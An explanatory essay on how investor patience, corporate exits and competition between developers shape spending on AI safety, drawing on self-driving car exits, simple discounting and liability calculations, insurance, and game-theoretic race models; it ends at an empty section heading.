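# How investor patience and corporate exits affect safety investment in AI development

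## What investor patience and corporate exits have to do with safety

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often lose money for years, and investors, parent companies or stock-market shareholders cover the losses. Safety work draws on the same funds. Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that a developer commits, and the release delays it accepts, to lower the chance or size of harm from a system. Investor patience is how long, and through how much bad news, a funder keeps paying without demanding revenue, a launch or a sale. Patience often ends in an exit, in which an owner or investor ends its involvement through a sale, public listing, merger or closure. A funder's deadline can arrive before engineers finish testing, and an exit can transfer the technology to new owners who are more careful or less careful than the previous ones.

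Self-driving cars show how hard it is to tell whether corporate exits improve safety. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen pulled out of Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis (driverless taxis) of its subsidiary Cruise in 2024. The three ventures had absorbed billions of dollars. People still dispute whether these exits made the roads safer, partly because they disagree about how safe the surviving robotaxis are. Fortune (2026) reported a claim by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, that its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The same article included a remark by David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, has since given a firmer answer for Waymo alone. Its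 *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places.

That figure doesn't include the effect of the exits. Estimating it would require knowing how safely Uber's, Argo's and Cruise's cars would have driven with more funding, and how many miles they would have taken over from human drivers. Closing a careless developer removes a danger, but if the developer would have become as safe as Waymo, closing it leaves those miles to human drivers, who crash more often.

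### Who pays for the losses, and what they can ask for

A young technology company raises money in rounds, selling newly issued shares to investors at an agreed price and living on the proceeds until the next round. Its runway is how long it can operate before the cash runs out. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, reported that Uber had sold about 14% of its self-driving unit to SoftBank, Toyota and Denso for $1 billion in 2019, and that the unit was burning roughly $500 million a year. At that rate, $1 billion would last two years. A three-month halt to look into a fault would cost about $125 million, an eighth of the outside partners' investment, whether or not the engineers found anything.

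Venture capital firms, which buy most early rounds, usually hold preferred shares. In a sale, these pay out before the shares of founders and staff, and they often come with a board seat and a veto over a sale or a new share issue. Venture investors can rarely demand their money back on a given day. They have the most influence when the company needs its next round, because they can decline to join it and new investors tend to see that refusal as a warning. A venture fund also typically has to return money to its backers after about ten years, so a company that is still testing in year eight is a problem for the fund even if the tests are going well.

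Some investors pay in tranches, parts of an agreed sum that fall due only when the company meets a stated condition. If that condition is a driverless launch by June, managers have a strong reason to launch by then, but if it is passing an outside safety assessment, they have a reason to take the time needed to pass.

A corporate parent needs no such clause because it normally controls the unit's board and sets its budget. It can stop funding at any planning round, or carry a loss-making unit for far longer than a venture fund would. But its managers answer to shareholders. GM (2024) justified ending robotaxi funding by citing its "capital allocation priorities", the time and resources the business would still need, and growing competition, and expected to cut spending by more than $1 billion a year. *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022)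 reports that Ford's finance chief put a return on full self-driving more than five years away, and that the two chief executives who had made the Argo alliance, one at each carmaker, had both already left. A parent's patience may depend on a particular executive. Outside investors can also put pressure on a parent. SoftBank, Benchmark and other investors in Uber spent months privately urging its chief executive to rethink the self-driving strategy, according to Chapman and Hull.

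Once a company is publicly listed, anyone can own its shares. Shareholders cannot withdraw their money from the company, but they can sell their shares to someone else, and a falling share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise more money. They also elect the directors, and in the United States they see the company's accounts every quarter. A company can only list when enough investors are willing to buy its shares. Argo was considering a listing 18 months before it closed. By the time it closed, shares in Aurora, the start-up that had bought Uber's self-driving unit, had fallen about 80% in a year, and Argo could find no new investors.

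Developers of general-purpose AI face the same pressures with larger sums. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, estimates that the cost of training leading models has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. If that trend continued, the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. A company whose costs grow this fast has to keep going back to its funders for more money.

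### Five kinds of exit

Corporate exits affect safety differently depending on who holds the technology afterwards and what happens to the people who know how it fails.

- In a sale, the staff, code and test records mostly pass to the buyer, and the buyer's standards replace the seller's. The seller may not leave altogether. Uber put $400 million into Aurora as part of the deal, and received a 26% stake and a board seat for its chief executive.
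- A closure ends the risk from that developer's own systems at once. It also scatters its knowledge. Argo had more than 2,000 workers; many got the chance to go on with automated driving at Ford or Volkswagen, and the others lost their jobs.
- In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. The safety team may or may not be among those it hires, and the old company may keep its customers without the people who understood the product.
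- A merger makes one developer out of two. The new company can pool two safety teams or decide that it has one too many.
- In a listing, the technology stays where it is. Early investors gain a way to sell, and the company gains runway along with legal duties of disclosure.

A divestiture is an exit in which a parent company sells or closes a unit. Consolidation happens when exits and mergers reduce the number of independent developers. Real cases don't always fit these definitions neatly. GM closed Cruise's robotaxi business, but it also bought out other shareholders and planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own.

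### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that investor impatience reduces spending on safety, and that the firms that exit the market tend to be the more careful ones. Safety work costs money now, and investors cannot see the accidents it prevents, so a manager short of cash will be tempted to cut it first. The developer that cuts safety work launches sooner and uses the launch to raise its next funding round, while a slower, more careful developer runs out of money. After this happens a few times, the survivors will include many companies that took risks and were lucky. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) drew a similar inference from economic theory, that where moving first brings a large advantage, firms tend to benefit from taking risks, and risk-taking may become common among those that survive.

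*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) applies the argument to frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. It describes how competition could cause a "race to the bottom", whether or not anyone intends it, and cites the concern in OpenAI's charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds a motive more closely tied to how long a company's money will last. It argues that the owners and managers of AI start-ups probably feel pressure to survive as well as to win, even when valuations are high.

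The rival hypothesis is that exits remove careless owners and leave wealthy, careful ones. A bad accident can use up investors' patience faster than slow progress does. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of the unit's cars had killed a pedestrian, and GM withdrew after a Cruise car had dragged one. Large owners can also wait longer, and they have more to lose. Limited liability means that owners can lose no more than they put in, so a start-up with little in the bank cannot pay for a great harm, whereas a company like Alphabet can. Bengio allowed for a milder version of this, in which the damage a risky release does to trust and reputation gives companies a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition would suggest. But if a company is so large that governments could not let it fail, its managers may expect a rescue and take more risk, although the evidence for this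 effect is mixed.

How exits affect safety depends on what causes them. Exits caused by accidents remove careless developers first, whereas slow launches remove the careful, and both causes are usually present. Chapman and Hull listed the pedestrian's death among the troubles of Uber's self-driving unit, along with a damaging lawsuit by Waymo and the industry's discovery that even basic self-driving would take far more time and money than anyone had expected. Their list doesn't show which of these troubles a more patient owner would have overlooked.

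A second key question is whether companies would use the extra time from patient investors to improve safety. A funder who grants another two years has not decided how the company will use them. The engineers could spend the time on testing, or on building a more capable system that needs even more testing.

### Measuring caution from outside

The natural test would be to compare safety investment before and after a change of funder, but company accounts have no standard line for safety. Much of the work improves both safety and sales, as when software recognises pedestrians better, and the revenue lost by delaying a release is not recorded as spending. For Cruise, even the total is uncertain. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* cites regulatory filings for $2.4 billion of investment by GM and more than $10 billion of operating losses since 2016, while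 Wessling (2024), in *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development*, reports that GM itself provided more than $10 billion. Without an agreed figure for what GM paid, outsiders have little hope of isolating the part spent on safety.

Theorists simplify the problem of measuring safety investment by choosing one input. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) counts the data points that a company collects for safety training. More data points reduce the cost of accidents and are assumed never to make the AI model less useful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) counts computing power, which a lab divides among capability research, safety research and customers. The same lab could score high on one measure and low on the other. Greater investment also may not improve safety much. In the second paper, adding computing power for safety research has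 relatively little effect if much of the progress in safety comes without dedicated computing power.

It is therefore more practical to look for signs of caution in a company's actions. Four such signs apply to both cars and AI models.

Testing before release is the most familiar sign of safety investment. Its value as evidence depends on how long the tests ran, who ran them, and whether a bad result could have stopped the launch. Willingness to halt is rarer and is stronger evidence because stopping costs money, and it is strongest when the company stops before a regulator orders it to. Candour with regulators means reporting incidents promptly and in full, including the parts that embarrass the company. It is especially important because outsiders often learn about the other signs from the company's own reports.

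The last sign, harm per unit of use, comes closest to what the public cares about, but calculating it requires a measure of use. US rules require companies to report crashes of self-driving cars but not the miles they drive. The IIHS researchers found 89 crashes involving Waymo vehicles, and 50 involving Cruise vehicles, that a person would probably have reported to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which had volunteered its driverless mileage. Without Cruise's mileage, they could not tell whether its 50 crashes were many or few. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind these figures, therefore limits its results to the driverless vehicles it covered. For a language model, the right unit of use isn't obvious. And where the feared harm is rare and very large, a rate of zero is weak evidence of safety, since a careless developer can also have a clean record for years.

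### The state of the direct evidence

Bengio's 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gave a reason to expect too little safety investment in this market. Leading models are expensive to train but cheap to serve to each additional user. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI an estimated $40 million, compared with a few cents per query to run it. The leader can therefore capture much of the market while the runner-up struggles, so companies are strongly tempted to skip tests if doing so would win them the lead. The report drew its support from theory and other industries, and said direct studies of safety investment in AI were "currently lacking".

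The 2026 edition restates the concern and helps explain the gap. Bengio and colleagues write that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, and that there is limited evidence on how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work over time. Developers keep private much of what they know about safety problems and internal test results, and incident reporting is also sparse. An outsider trying to relate a funding round to a change in testing would lack data on the testing.

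*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority, up from 68% a year earlier, and takes this as a sign of systemic underinvestment. It may well be one, but it does not show that impatient investors are the cause, because the same experts might have given the same answer about a field with unlimited money.

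There is no direct measurement of how investor patience and corporate exits affect safety investment in AI, so we have to combine several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. Economic models can isolate a single pressure, such as a short runway, but their conclusions depend on the modeller's assumptions. Experiments can change one condition while holding the others constant, but usually with small stakes and participants who don't run companies. Airlines, factories and nursing homes have accident records long enough to compare before and after a change in finances or ownership, but their technology is far more settled than AI. Self-driving companies are a closer match because they built AI systems with investors' money and some of them went through exits, but there were only a handful and each had several problems at once. The contracts and release decisions of frontier labs are the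 most direct evidence, but the companies choose much of what outsiders see.

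## Why a single company may underspend on safety

Take one company with no rivals, and ask when a single safety expense pays for itself. The company can spend a sum c today on a precaution, such as an extra round of tests, that makes an accident t years from now less likely. An owner who cares only about money will spend it if

c < Δp × L × s ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here Δp is the fall in the probability of the accident, L is the part of the loss the owner would bear, and s is the chance that the owner will still own the company when the accident happens. The discount rate r is the yearly return the owner demands for waiting. The cost c includes wages, computing power, and any losses from delaying a model's release. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, warned investors that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive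 position and its relations with customers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Suppose that $8 million of testing now would cut the chance of an accident in year 4 from 10% to 4%, and that the accident would cost the company $200 million in compensation. The expected saving is 6% of $200 million, or $12 million, but it arrives in four years.

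| Owner's situation | Value today of the expected saving | Does $8 million of testing pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% discount rate | $9.9 million | Yes |
| 15% discount rate | $6.9 million | No |
| 5%, with liability capped at $100 million | $4.9 million | No |
| 5%, with a 30% chance each year of an exit that passes the loss to others | $2.4 million | No |
| 5%, with both the cap and the chance of exit | $1.2 million | No |

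Every row assumes the same danger and the same tests. At a 5% discount rate, testing becomes unprofitable if the yearly chance of exit is just above 5% and the buyer pays nothing extra for a tested product. Venture funds have a ten-year horizon and usually exit sooner than a 5% yearly chance implies. With no exit expected, testing becomes unprofitable at a discount rate of about 10.7%, or with a liability cap below about $162 million.

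Impatience also changes which precautions a company takes. If the same accident could happen next year instead of in year 4, the saving would be worth $10.4 million even at a 15% discount rate, and the impatient owner would pay for the tests. So we should expect an impatient company to keep fixing faults that will embarrass it soon and to neglect those that might cause a disaster later.

All this assumes that the owner knows Δp, which nobody can measure well for a new technology. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, reviews research showing that people often round very small probabilities down to zero. A manager who does that will see no value in the precaution at any discount rate.

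### Managers and the share price

An owner may reasonably demand 15%, since many young companies fail. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) gives one reason managers might demand far more than their shareholders do. In Stein's model, investors cannot observe a company's lasting earning power, so they estimate it from current earnings. Managers can raise this year's earnings, unseen by investors, by skipping investments that would have paid off well next year. Managers care about today's share price because they may sell shares soon, because a takeover could force them to sell, or because the company will have to issue new shares to pay for its plans.

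In Stein's model, investors know that managers inflate earnings, and they mark every company down to allow for it. If one manager stopped inflating, investors would still mark that company down, and it would look weaker than it is. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer an outcome that neither can reach alone.

The return that managers demand on an invisible one-year investment, h, follows from

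1 + h = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + πa ÷ r)

where π is the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell at the current price, and a is the weight, between 0 and 1, that investors give to current earnings when they forecast later ones. If π is zero, managers demand the same return as shareholders. With illustrative values of 5% for r, 10% for π and 0.1 for a, they demand 40%. A company with thin cash reserves behaves like one with a high π, because it will soon need to sell new shares.

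This applies only to spending that investors cannot distinguish from ordinary costs. Stein expected managers to spare new factories, which anyone can see. Some safety work is also visible, such as a published test result or a large, named research team, but much of it isn't. For example, the extra week an engineer spends tracing a near miss appears in the accounts as salary. The model predicts that managers will cut this sort of work.

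Stein describes a suggestive case. Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker, financed small technology firms whose yearly losses did not appear in its own income statement. After accounting standards changed in 1985, those losses counted against its reported profits. Its investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its spending on in-house research kept growing. This is only one company, and its managers may have had other reasons for cutting the investment.

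Start-ups are a partial exception. When a company's future depends on a product that doesn't exist yet, investors learn little from current earnings, so a is close to zero. In the example above, the return that managers demand would fall from 40% to about 17%. Stein also points out that merging a research company into a mature business can make things worse, because investors do draw conclusions from the mature company's earnings, and managers may cut the research to protect them. But the mature business can also supply cash, so the research unit doesn't have to raise it from the market. A carmaker that owns a self-driving unit is subject to both effects, and we can't tell from the model alone which is larger.

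Many economists took the opposite view, that pressure from investors is healthy because it stops managers from wasting money on pet projects. Stein concedes that the two theories are hard to tell apart. Companies tend to cut investment after a debt-financed buyout, but the cuts could have removed waste, good projects or both. Share prices also tend to rise when companies announce new investment, which seems to show that markets reward long-term investment. Stein argues that prices would rise even if managers were investing too little, because they would be announcing only their very best projects.

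*Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* raises a simpler objection, that in a perfect market even a shareholder who plans to sell next month gains from a long-term investment, because the share price rises before the investment pays off. I think this is right for investments the market can see, but it offers little reassurance about safety work that looks like overhead to investors.

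### Owners who cannot pay for the harm

The loss term L shrinks when a company could do more harm than it can pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so it treats any larger loss as a $100 million loss. It may build a plant it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely. In Shavell's model, a company that must pay for any harm it causes takes no care if its assets are low enough, and more care as its assets grow.

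Dari Mattiacci (2003) stresses that the effect depends on the kind of precaution. If the owner can pay at most $100 million, halving the chance of a $200 million accident still has some value to the owner, but reducing the damage from $200 million to $120 million has none, because the owner would pay $100 million either way. Containment measures, which limit an accident after it has begun, are therefore especially easy for a poor company to neglect.

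A negligence rule can strengthen the incentive to test, because a company that has taken proper care owes nothing even if an accident follows. If $8 million of testing met the court's standard, it would remove the whole 10% chance of paying $100 million. That expected liability is worth $8.2 million today, so the tests would be just worthwhile for the capped company. But a court has to know what proper care is, and a new technology may have no agreed standard.

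Owners can also arrange to have little to lose by financing their company in ways that keep its assets out of victims' reach. The economists Che and Spier give the example of New York, where taxi and livery accidents rose by 41% in the 1990s and many victims, often bystanders, could not collect the damages that courts had awarded them.

A likely exit weakens an owner's incentive to prevent accidents of every size, whereas a $100 million cap on liability does not change the incentive to prevent a $50 million accident. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the injurer who cannot pay from the "disappearing defendant", whom the victims never catch. An owner who has sold the company resembles the disappearing defendant.

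The owners of a company close to bankruptcy have a further reason to take risks. Suppose a company has assets worth $40 million and owes lenders $50 million next year. If it carries on carefully, the lenders take everything. If it skips its tests and launches early, it has a 20% chance of being worth $150 million and an 80% chance of being worth nothing. The early launch cuts the company's expected value from $40 million to $30 million, but it raises the owners' expected payout from zero to $20 million. Most start-ups have little debt, but investors' preferred shares, which pay out first in a sale, can give founders and staff a similar reason to take risks.

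Financial trouble can make a company more or less careful, depending on what is most likely to make it fail. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which owners also want to keep the company's future profits. If the company is most likely to fail because of a lawsuit after an accident, it may take even more care than a rich company would. If it is more likely to fail because of poor sales, it takes less care than its low assets alone would predict. The article suggests that many AI start-ups will be in the second position, because falling behind is a more immediate threat to them than a rare catastrophe. The records of older industries can be used to check whether companies short of cash have more accidents.

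### Customers, reputation and buyers

Safety can be profitable even without the threat of lawsuits, because customers will pay more for a product they can see is safer, and the extra revenue offsets the cost of making it safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the example of "hallucinations", the false statements that language models present as fact. Hallucinations discourage banks and other cautious customers, so a developer that eliminated them would gain a great deal of business. Customers don't create the same incentive to prevent accidents that harm people with no connection to the company, or to reduce dangers so rare that customers never notice a difference.

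Reputation increases L, because an accident costs a company future sales as well as compensation. In the example with a $100 million cap, the testing becomes worthwhile if the accident would also destroy about $62 million of future profits. This is probably the best reason to doubt that companies with few assets will be reckless. But a company shares part of its reputation with the rest of its industry, and it can't protect that part from other companies' accidents by testing its own models. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic warned in its filing of the consequences of a serious incident at any frontier lab, even if its own models had caused no harm.

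In principle, a buyer can solve the problem of exits. Suppose the owner is certain to sell in year 2 to a buyer who also uses a 5% discount rate and would bear the whole $200 million loss in year 4. The buyer will lower its offer by the expected loss, which is $18.1 million for an untested product and $7.3 million for a tested one. Testing therefore raises the sale price by $10.9 million, which is worth $9.9 million today. Testing was worth the same amount to an owner who stayed, so the seller pays for the tests.

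If the buyer cannot tell whether the seller did the tests, the price is the same either way, so the seller saves $8 million by skipping them. Buyers expect this and deduct $18.1 million from every offer, including offers to sellers who did test. Sellers would be better off if buyers could check, and each would pay up to $1.9 million for an assessment that buyers trusted. If buyers paid this reduced price whenever they failed to confirm the tests, they would have to confirm genuine tests more than 81% of the time for a seller to gain by testing.

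A buyer could not reliably tell careful companies from careless ones by their accident records, because even after year 4, 96% of the careful companies and 90% of the careless ones would have had no accident. A buyer also lowers its offer only for losses it expects to bear itself. If its liability were capped at $100 million, it would pay only half as much extra for the tests, and the seller would skip them even if the buyer could see everything.

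### Why patience is not enough

Extra patience only helps with losses that the owner eventually bears. In the example, even the most patient owner possible, who has a discount rate of zero and will never sell, would pay at most $12 million for the precaution, which is 6% of the owner's $200 million loss. If the accident would also do $600 million of harm to people who can't claim compensation, the expected saving to everyone together would be 6% of $800 million, or $48 million. A precaution costing $20 million would then be well worth buying, but the owner would still refuse.

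Stronger liability law would make a company pay for more of the harm it causes others, but victims have to prove who caused the harm, which could be very hard if many AI systems from different developers had interacted. Disclosure rules mostly serve investors. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

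Some owners accept wider duties. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. For such a company, L could include some harm to outsiders. The directors would decide how much, since their duty to balance these interests doesn't set the weight of each.

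### Insurance as a partial remedy

Insurance can turn a distant, uncertain loss into a yearly premium. If the company with the $100 million cap had to insure against the full $200 million, a fair premium for year 4 would be $20 million without the tests and $8 million with them. The $12 million saving is worth $9.9 million today, so the company would run the tests after all.

Few companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for would buy full liability insurance voluntarily. Shavell considers someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. Seventy percent of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear. The law can require companies to insure, but in Shavell's model this improves safety only if the insurer can observe how much care the company takes. If the insurer can't, the premium is the same for everyone, and a fully insured company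 takes no care at all, which makes it less safe than if it were uninsured and had its own assets at stake.

Besides setting premiums, insurers can inspect customers, refuse them cover, make them bear part of each loss, and pay for safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies of environmental damage in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes, and proposes a narrow requirement for frontier labs to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer. The proposal depends on that insurer being able to judge the safety of systems that their own developers don't fully understand.

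Some possible losses may also be too large to insure. The article puts the limit of commercial cover for one company at about $20 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly predicts that catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers, and that larger ones, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, would be almost uninsurable. It also predicts that insurers will struggle with criminal misuse of AI. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that Anthropic told investors its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay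 for even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

For the richest labs, $20 billion of cover would add little to what they already stand to lose. In 2025, a sudden liability of that size could plausibly have bankrupted most AI start-ups. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026. The cover would therefore increase the sum at risk by only about 15%. Not all of Anthropic's money would be available to victims, because the company had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power.

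## What models of rival AI companies say about consolidation and patience

A company with rivals has a further reason to skip tests, because its customers may not wait. Economists study such situations with game theory, which models how each company's best choice depends on what the others do. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no company would want to change on its own. They can study consolidation by varying the number of companies in the game, and patience by varying the discount rate.

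### Small leads leave little room for safety

Much of this work goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. A team's safety level, from 0 to 1, is the chance that its AI causes no disaster, and extra safety slows the team down. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and only its safety level affects the risk of disaster, because the others then stop work. If the winner's AI causes no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. The losers therefore don't mind who won when e = 0, while losing is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

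Suppose two teams know each other's skill, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chose full safety, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.8, which it would prefer to the payoff of 0.5 from losing. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.4 to remove the runner-up's incentive to do this. At that point the runner-up could win only with a safety level below 0.2, and losing gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

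More teams make this worse because they tend to shrink the lead. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second best by an average of 1/3 when there are two teams, but only 1/6 when there are five. Leads are also small when teams differ little in skill and win mainly by taking risks. *Racing to the Precipice* concludes that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when leads are small for this second reason. It also concludes that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other.

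In the example, an exit helps only if the runner-up leaves. If the fifth-placed company closes, the pressure on the leader doesn't change.

### The most reckless company sets the standard

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about the number of companies. In this model, every company sells a product and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser limits make the product stronger, but if any company's limits are looser than some unknown threshold, all the companies suffer a catastrophe. A company that is stricter than its loosest rival loses sales without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium they all adopt the same limits. How strict those limits can be depends only on the company that most wants to win.

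The pressure on that company to loosen its limits is

α × (N − 1) × π ÷ (N × (N + π))

where N is the number of companies, α is how decisively a stronger product wins, and π is what winning is worth to the company as a multiple of what a catastrophe would cost it. The higher the pressure, the looser the strictest limits that the companies can sustain.

When π is small, the pressure is highest with two companies and falls as more enter, because a slight edge is less likely to decide who wins. Polborn therefore calls two rivals the worst case, though a single developer would be safer than any number of competitors. But by this formula, two companies are the worst case only if π is below 1, and limited liability makes a high π plausible. If π is 10 and α is 1, the pressure is 0.42 with two companies, 0.51 with three and 0.54 with four, then slowly declines.

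Which company leaves can matter far more than how many remain. With two careful companies (each with a π of 0.1), one reckless company (with a π of 0.5) and α again set at 1, the pressure is 0.095. If the reckless company leaves, the pressure falls to 0.024, but if one of the careful companies leaves, it rises slightly, to 0.100.

Even if the most reckless company leaves, the others may not adopt strict limits. In Polborn's model, having no limits is always an equilibrium too, because a company can't reduce the risk by being careful if its rivals are completely reckless.

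### Dividing a fixed pool of money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls "doom" but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of doom when it arrives is higher.

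A much simpler calculation shows why. Suppose each firm splits its budget between speed and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the industry's spending on speed, and the chance that its AI is safe is the fraction of its budget spent on safety. It gets the prize only if it wins and its AI is safe. In equilibrium, two equal firms each spend a third of their budgets on speed, three firms spend two fifths, and ten firms spend 47%. Firms spend more on speed when there are more of them because speed takes chances of winning from rivals, and a firm that starts with a tenth of those chances has more to take than one that starts with half. Dividing the same money among ten firms instead of two lowers the chance that the winner's AI is safe from 67% to 53%.

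Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also explain why firms might race toward something they expect to harm them. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 200 whoever causes it, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Winning is worth 60 − 80 = −20 on average, so each firm would prefer that nobody raced. But if a rival would otherwise finish first, losing is worth −80, so the firm is better off trying to win.

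Making the catastrophe ten times as bad wouldn't change this decision, because winning would still be 60 better than losing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two parties in which the shared catastrophe likewise cancels out of each party's choice. This happens only if the risk is the same whoever wins. A firm that believes its rivals are more dangerous than it is has an even stronger reason to race.

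In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms are in this position only above a critical market size. Below it, a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI even after allowing for the risk. Giving every firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk at arrival reverses at the critical size. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, says that with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because developers can spend more on it alongside capability. It follows that in a crowded market, extra money makes arrival more dangerous as well as earlier.

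A generous investor could therefore make a race safer if two or three labs are competing, but more dangerous if there are ten. Dziuda similarly suggests that governments limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. According to UChicago Harris, a publicly funded project that put safety first could also help, partly by encouraging private developers to be more cautious.

### When patient companies slow down together

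In a race that lasts for years, companies can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government help, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged that September. In their model, each firm can at any time set its speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and the risk may grow with the gap.

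The model has two main patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms go at full speed forever. In pacing, the leader holds back until the other firm catches up, and the two then advance together at the speed of safety research. If the firms start too far ahead of safety research, they may race even under the pacing strategy, because they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up.

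Whether racing, pacing or both are stable depends on the "effective hazard", which measures how dangerous it is to race starting from the point where capability and safety are level. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Below the lower cutoff, firms whose capability starts level with safety cannot sustain pacing. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable. Above the upper cutoff, racing is unstable because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

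In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The discount rate is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9, which leaves both patterns stable. Pacing would be better for both firms. But a firm with a small lead races against a rival that always races, because slowing down would earn it 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once.

Putting other discount rates into the same formula shows how much patience can matter. The unit of time is arbitrary, so a rate of 3 doesn't mean 300% a year.

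| Discount rate | Effective hazard | Stable patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | Racing |
| 3 | 0.90 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 1.26 | Pacing |

Patience has this effect because the risk in the example keeps growing as capability gets further ahead of safety, and a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. If the risk instead jumped to a fixed level as soon as capability passed safety, the discount rate would not affect which patterns are stable.

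A firm with a low discount rate may still lack the money to wait. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost and that a firm keeps earning profits during a pause, so their model examines whether firms that can afford to wait would choose to. The owners of Uber's loss-making self-driving unit could not have waited indefinitely, however much they cared about the future.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. If g is a half, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. An outside evaluator that reported on unreleased models could shorten the delay, and they suggest METR, which tests frontier models, as an example.

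This is nearly the opposite of the result in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where knowing more about rivals made the race more dangerous. In that model, each team chooses a safety level once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can only cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival that speeds up, but the threat works only if they can see each other. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to how frontier labs operate, since labs release models repeatedly and can change their plans between releases.

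### Three labs in a hurry

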